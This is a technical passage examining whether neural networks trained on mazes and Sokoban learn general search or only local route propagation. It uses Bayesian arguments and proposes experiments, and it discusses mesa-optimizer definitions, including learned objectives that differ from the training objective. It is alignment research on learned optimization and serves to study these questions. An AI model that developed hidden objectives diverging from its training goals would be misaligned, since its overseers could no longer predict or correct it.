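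Sometimes the designers also build in the locality. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) ran a transformer repeatedly to carry out the steps of a depth-first search through mazes without loops. At each step, the input marks the current square and its four neighbours as editable. These are the same five squares that the flood-fill kernel covers, so the designers have supplied the neighbourhood that attention leaves out. They also supply a stack, a list from which the network always takes the newest entry, so it never has to search the board for the last branch it skipped. The network still has to learn what to do at each step, but not that steps should be local or how to backtrack. The repeated transformer of Salvatori and colleagues had similar help, and solved far more mazes when its connections followed the corridors.

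Evidence that transformers can discover search from rewards is mostly theoretical so far. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a transformer that learns to search without traces to copy, and the transformer it constructs carries out a randomised depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi also analyse how training can produce depth-first search, but they fix the first layer in advance and use a carefully balanced set of training problems. Depth-first search doesn't produce a spreading front, because it follows one branch at a time. Following one branch suits written reasoning, where each token usually names one square.

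### Many branches in one vector

A model can avoid choosing one square per token if it doesn't write its steps down. In Coconut, a method from Hao and co-authors, a language model feeds its last internal vector, called a *continuous thought*, back in as the next input. Hanlin Zhu and co-authors proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that a continuous thought can hold many frontier nodes at once.

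The construction gives every node a its own vector e(a). The thought after t steps is roughly the sum of the vectors of all nodes within t links of the start. Each link from a to b has a token whose key matches e(a) and whose value is e(b). Because the thought contains the vectors of many nodes, attention picks up the links leaving all of them together, which gives

new thought ≈ old thought + sum of e(b) over all links from a node already in the thought.

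The network then rescales the result so that no node dominates. Take a graph in which the start leads to A and B, A leads to C, B leads to D, and C leads to the goal:

```
thought 0:   start
thought 1:   start, A, B
thought 2:   start, A, B, C, D
thought 3:   start, A, B, C, D, goal
```

This is the flood-fill update on a graph, with every branch growing in parallel. A model that writes its steps as text would have to choose between A and B, and might have to go back and try the other. Zhu and co-authors also report that training produced such mixtures without any instruction to explore several paths at once.

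Convolutional networks store the front on a map with a place for each square. Here the front is stored in one vector, and the links in the input determine how it moves, so nodes far apart in the text can be neighbours in the search. Nodes become hard to tell apart when one vector holds too many of them, so this method is probably less practical for a large open maze than for a small graph.

### Which ingredient carries over

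Repeating a transformer block makes the network recurrent, but it doesn't limit each step to a short distance. Like recurrent convolutional networks, looped transformers can work through a long chain in order and go further when they run for longer. However, how far they move in each loop depends on how many loops they are allowed in training and which intermediate answers are rewarded.

Even the ordered progress may come more from the task than from recurrence. The clearest fronts appear in tasks where each part of the answer depends on the part before it, and the single-pass transformers that climbed trees link by link showed the same ordered progress without looping. A maze requires this order less strictly, because a network can work on many corridors at once and join or discard the pieces. None of the studies of HRM and TRM shows a front moving from square to square through a maze, even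 though both networks are recurrent.

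## How much does a spreading front say about training discovering general search?

A convolutional network that performed a general search would have to use local updates, because it has almost no other way to move information around the board. Its plans would probably spread from square to square, but so would the plans of a network that only extends routes. Observing a spreading front therefore does little to distinguish the two, as a short calculation shows.

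### The weight of a front

An observation supports a hypothesis only as far as it is likelier under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Here the rivals are general search, carried out through local updates, and local propagation without general search. Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(observation | general search) / P(observation | propagation alone).

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.20 that a network performs general search. We expect a front with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.8 if it only propagates. After we see a front, the probability of general search becomes

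(0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22.

If another finding has probability 0.6 under general search and 0.1 under propagation alone, the same formula gives general search a probability of 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. A searching network is less likely to produce this finding than to produce a front, but the finding is much better evidence for general search, because only the ratio between its probabilities under the two explanations matters.

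The architecture is the reason for putting the probability of a front without search at 0.8. Someone who hadn't considered small kernels might put it at 0.1 and end up with a probability of 0.69 for general search instead of 0.22. That 0.1 is hard to defend, because convolutional networks also spread activity when they label shapes or the inside of a curve, which involves no planning.

Collecting more pictures of spreading fronts doesn't help much. Ten independent fronts would raise the 0.20 to about 0.45, but fronts from one network are far from independent. The network runs the same kernels on every level, so after seeing plans spread on one level, we expect them to spread on the next, whichever hypothesis is true.

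### Squares and arrangements

A front in a maze visits squares. An ordinary search program for Sokoban visits *arrangements*, each of which specifies where the agent and all the boxes are. On a board with 64 open squares, there are 635,376 ways to place four identical boxes, and the agent can stand on any of the other 60 squares. That makes

635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560

arrangements, while a front that crosses the whole board visits 64 squares. (Walls reduce both numbers, and play can't reach every arrangement from a given start.)

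The larger number matters because boxes get in each other's way. With a single box there are only 64 × 63 = 4,032 arrangements. If four boxes never interfered, a solver could plan for each one separately. It has to consider them jointly when pushing one box blocks another's route, or when a box must be moved aside and brought back later.

A front can also spread over arrangements, because flood fill works on any graph. It is breadth-first search when the graph's links are legal moves between arrangements. But a DRC(3,3) doesn't have room to mark each arrangement separately, since its recurrent state on a 10×10 grid contains 19,200 numbers (two sets of 3,200 for each of its three layers). It also has little time to visit arrangements one after another, since an episode lasts at most 120 moves, or 360 ticks.

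The plans researchers have decoded from these networks are routes over squares, and the routes for all the boxes share one map. The long-term channels add some information about order, but the plans still contain much less information than a record of how the whole board will look after each push.

Performance with extra boxes is consistent with this. DRC(3,3) did almost as well with seven boxes as with four, even though seven boxes can be arranged on an open board in about 35 billion ways, roughly 930 times as many as four. A method that extends routes for several boxes at once would need little extra time to handle the added boxes, whereas one that examined a fixed share of the arrangements would need far more.

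### What Sokoban's difficulty implies

In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban is *PSPACE-complete*, which researchers often cite as a reason to use it to study planning. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is complete if every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it.

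Complexity theorists believe that the time needed to solve some problems in PSPACE grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If they are right, no method whose running time stays within such a power can solve every Sokoban level on boards of every size. A DRC whose total number of updates grows only as a fixed power of the board's width would therefore fail on some levels, however well we trained it.

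The theorem that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete covers the hardest levels as boards grow, so it implies very little about levels with four boxes on an 8×8 board. There are finitely many such levels, and a large enough table could list a solution for each. The theorem also doesn't imply that typical levels are hard. A small DRC still solved about 95% of the easiest set of levels when researchers erased its memory before every move. A high score on a PSPACE-complete puzzle is therefore not evidence that a network's method can handle the puzzle's worst cases.

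The theorem doesn't explain the network's failures on large boards either. The zigzag levels that DRC(3,3) fails on are long but simple, and a search program would solve them easily.

Practical planners don't search exhaustively, so comparing a front with 38 million arrangements could be unfair. A* can leave most arrangements unexamined, and the chess program Stockfish discards most lines of play. Taufeeque and colleagues make the same point when they compare their network with A*, Stockfish and AlphaZero's tree search, which all use heuristics to choose which positions to expand.

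The number of arrangements examined is therefore a poor test of whether something is a search, and what the planner examines is a better one. A* may examine only a few hundred arrangements, but each reflects the combined effect of all the pushes so far, so A* can detect when a push for one box has trapped another. A route over squares doesn't include that combined effect unless another mechanism adds it.

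An explicit search also keeps its advantage on hard levels. Guez and colleagues ran Levin Tree Search on their hardest Sokoban set, using a small DRC to suggest moves. The search solved 94% of the levels in ten hours, while a DRC(9,1) playing on its own solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A search over arrangements can therefore solve many levels that the network misses in normal play. But the tree search had more than twelve times as long, so the DRC's method may still be capable of solving the remaining levels.

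### What the network gains from extra time

Extra thinking time could distinguish the two hypotheses better than solve rates do, because searching arrangements and extending routes should take longest on different levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. The time a level needed did not correlate with the number of arrangements that A* expanded on it. This favours route extension but isn't conclusive because, as they note, the network could be searching with a different heuristic, which would make different levels hard for it.

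Extra time also helps only up to a point. Six idle moves at the start raised the solve rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly with more than 16. A systematic search should solve more levels when given more time, or at least no fewer.

Bush and colleagues tested the effect of distance directly. In their levels, one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it seals the corridor and can't finish the level. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 idle moves to solve at least half the levels. During those moves, the decoded plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the plan reached the mouth, the agent changed its first push.

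They present this as evidence of search. The result shows that the plan affects a decision the agent can't undo, which is good evidence of planning in their sense. But we would also expect one extra move for every four squares from a front moving at a steady pace. A search program such as A* would take longer in a longer corridor too, so the result does little to distinguish the hypotheses.

The same is true of a habit that the 2024 study calls *pacing*. The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Giving it six idle moves first eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Training seems to have taught the agent to take extra time for its calculation, which would be useful whether it was searching arrangements or waiting for two routes to meet.

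### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The disagreement about these networks is partly about definitions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaving well isn't enough to meet this definition. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but its designers did the optimizing, and the cap itself runs no search.

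Taufeeque and colleagues say their analysis settles whether *agentic* mesa-optimizers exist, ones that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. They point to the network's internal planning process and to a learned value function, since activity in the path channels works somewhat like an estimate of how good a move is. Unlike the training reward, this learned value function includes no penalty for each step. They treat this as a harmless example of a learned objective that differs from the training objective.

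On a loose reading, the network fits the definition fairly well, because it builds competing partial paths and keeps one according to a quantity it stores. It fits a stricter reading less well, because its preference for short paths comes from how fast activity spreads, and nothing in the path channels represents that preference as an objective. Their 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this stricter sense. The network does compare directions on a square, but that is still less than comparing the outcomes of complete plans.

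Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban analyses, considers the maze solver technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points in a maze. But he thinks the range of goals it can pursue is too narrow for us to learn much from it about more capable systems. Even calling it technically an optimizer may be generous, because dead-end filling doesn't propose or score routes.

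Commenters on a post about transformers also disagreed over how much a system must be able to change its goal to count as an optimizer. The post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, describes research in which small transformers behaved as if they were running gradient descent on the examples in their input. One commenter, davidad, called this strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice. Another, nostalgebraist, replied that the transformers could reduce only one fixed kind of error, and that calling a system an optimizer is meaningless unless it can adapt to a different objective, since any program maximises some function we could invent to fit it.

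This objection applies only partly to the maze and Sokoban networks, because they accept a new goal square or new targets with every level. But each network always performs the same task with those inputs. For example, neither can switch to finding the fastest route across squares that take different times to cross, unless training has prepared it for that.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a definition based on mechanism might exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. They looked for generalisation across many layouts, learning from little data and use of extra thinking time. These are reasonable signs of planning but weak evidence for general search. For example, DT-Net handles much larger mazes and benefits from extra iterations, yet its answers almost always match those of dead-end filling, a method specific to mazes.

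Guez and colleagues call the biases of convolution and recurrence weak. But they also describe what the network learned as approximate planning tailored to the domain, which is compatible with those biases having a large effect on a puzzle that suits them.

Bush and colleagues are more confident that the Sokoban agent plans, but more cautious about what that implies. For example, they count the agent's redirecting one of two boxes headed for the same target as a sign of evaluation. Yet they say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered", and they call for more work on the role of architecture. DRC is fairly generic, but Sokoban is not a generic environment, because it suits two-way planning so well.

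### When should training produce search?

Hubinger and colleagues also tried to predict when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. One of their arguments uses a toy model of a fixed training budget P. Training can spend part of the budget on building a learned algorithm that does x units of optimisation on each problem it meets, at a cost of f(x). It spreads the rest over N kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy. The optimisation available for any one problem is then

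(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, if f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, as long as the budget allows it. That is 5 for 10 kinds of problem and 50 for 100. The more varied the problems, the greater the advantage of building an algorithm that solves each one when it arrives.

Their second argument is about compression. A general procedure for finding paths is shorter to write down than a list of turns for one long maze, so a training process that favours short descriptions might find a procedure that solves every maze, even if it trained on only one.

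Both arguments seem right about memorised solutions, but they don't account for the kind of rule that maze networks learn. Dead-end filling is a short rule that works on every loop-free maze and adapts to each one, but it doesn't score candidate routes. Variety and compression favour it over memorisation just as they favour search. If the rule is also shorter than a search program, training biased towards short descriptions should produce the rule instead of search.

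Hubinger and colleagues also expect architecture to matter. They list weight sharing among the sources of a bias towards simple solutions, and they expect recurrence and memory to make mesa-optimizers more likely, because a network that can save partial results has more time to finish a long calculation. DRC has all of these features, so on their account it is comparatively likely to learn search. This could justify a prior above 0.20 in the calculation for DRC, and it is a reason not to use the same prior for networks without those features. But shared weights and repeated updates suit local propagation at least as well as search, so they make both hypotheses more likely.

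They also consider *reachability*. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it has difficulty finding an algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Route extension is probably easier to find, because a kernel that extends a path by a single square already helps on easy levels, and one that extends it farther helps on more of them. A search over arrangements must be able to represent, predict and compare future boards before any one of these abilities helps much. No experiment has measured this difference in Sokoban, but it is a reason to expect training to find route extension first.

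### Does it matter where a search came from?

One objection to this emphasis on architecture is that every learned algorithm depends on both architecture and training. On this view, a network that searches is still searching even if its kernels made the search easy to learn.

The reply is correct about whether *this* network searches. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, count TreeQN as an optimizer, although its designers built in the tree search and training did not discover it. Similarly, if DRC evaluated plans and chose the best, it would still be searching even though convolution had moved the information around. Someone worried about what a particular network might do needs to know what it computes, and can ignore how it came to compute that.

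The reply also shows that it's confused to call a plan 60% architecture and 40% training, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. We can still ask how the plan would change if the architecture or the training changed.

But it does not show whether training would find search in a different network. The causes matter a lot here, because if part of the behaviour depends on small kernels, that part may disappear without them. Looped transformers, for instance, are recurrent but have no small kernels, and researchers haven't found a front crossing their mazes square by square. To predict what training will produce in a language model, we need to know which parts of the Sokoban result would hold in its architecture.

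Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the main components of their planner in four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random start. They found path channels and extension kernels in all four, and competition between directions in most or all of them. This is more direct evidence than the networks' similar solve rates, and it makes it very unlikely that the planner was an accident of one training run. In the network they studied most closely, the competition was absent for the first 10 million steps of training and in place by 19 million, so it clearly developed during training. But all five networks share the same architecture and puzzle, so these repeats can't show whether training would produce the same planner in other settings. Taufeeque and colleagues say that a transformer, a convolutional ResNet or an LSTM without a map might learn a different algorithm.

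The two questions can therefore have different answers. The DRC agent could be a mesa-optimizer and still provide little evidence about other architectures. Even if it doesn't search, larger networks trained on more varied problems might learn to search.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

A useful test makes the two hypotheses predict different results. Some obvious tests don't. Moving the targets, for example, gives the network a new goal in one sense, but a network that merely grows routes backwards from targets would pass easily. Changing what counts as a good plan is more informative. We could make some squares expensive to cross and train the network on levels where the cheap route is also the one that connects first. Levels where the two differ would then show whether it compares costs or follows the faster connection. (Hubinger and colleagues use a similar example,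 in which an agent trained on mazes with red doors may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things.)

Changing the rules would test whether the network's method is separate from its knowledge of Sokoban. If the agent could also pull boxes, a DRC trained on the usual rules would probably fail to plan any pulls. This would not be fair evidence against search, because A* with the wrong rules would fail too. A fairer test would train one network on many sets of rules, include the current rules in its input, and then give it a new combination of rules. A general search could use the new rules to predict what each move does, while a network with a separate extension kernel for each familiar rule would have nothing suitable for the new combination.

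To separate the route from the geometry of the board, we could add pairs of distant portals, so that a box pushed into one comes out of the other, and vary their positions between levels. A plan would be following the structure of the problem if it reached one portal and continued from its partner, and following the kernels if it kept growing across the squares in between. Failure in a DRC would be hard to interpret, since small kernels make such jumps slow for any method. We would learn more about what training finds by running the same test on a transformer, where distance is not an obstacle.

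The most direct test for Sokoban would use pairs of levels in which each box's route is the same length in both levels, but the boxes interfere with each other in only one. For instance, one box might have to leave its target to let another pass and then return. A network that searches over arrangements of boxes should need more time on the levels with interference but solve many of them, whereas a network that only extends and reconciles separate routes should do much worse on them and gain little from extra time.

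Bush and colleagues have some evidence in this direction from the sealed corridors and the boxes that competed for one target, but both conflicts are simple. When a plan reaches the mouth of the corridor from inside, the conflict appears on a single square, where a local rule can detect it. The same is true when two boxes share a target. In harder levels, the conflict would lie in the order of the pushes, so every box's route would look fine on its own and a local rule couldn't detect the conflict on any single square. Consistent success on such levels, including ones with kinds of conflict that never occurred in training, would be much more likely under general search than under propagation alone.
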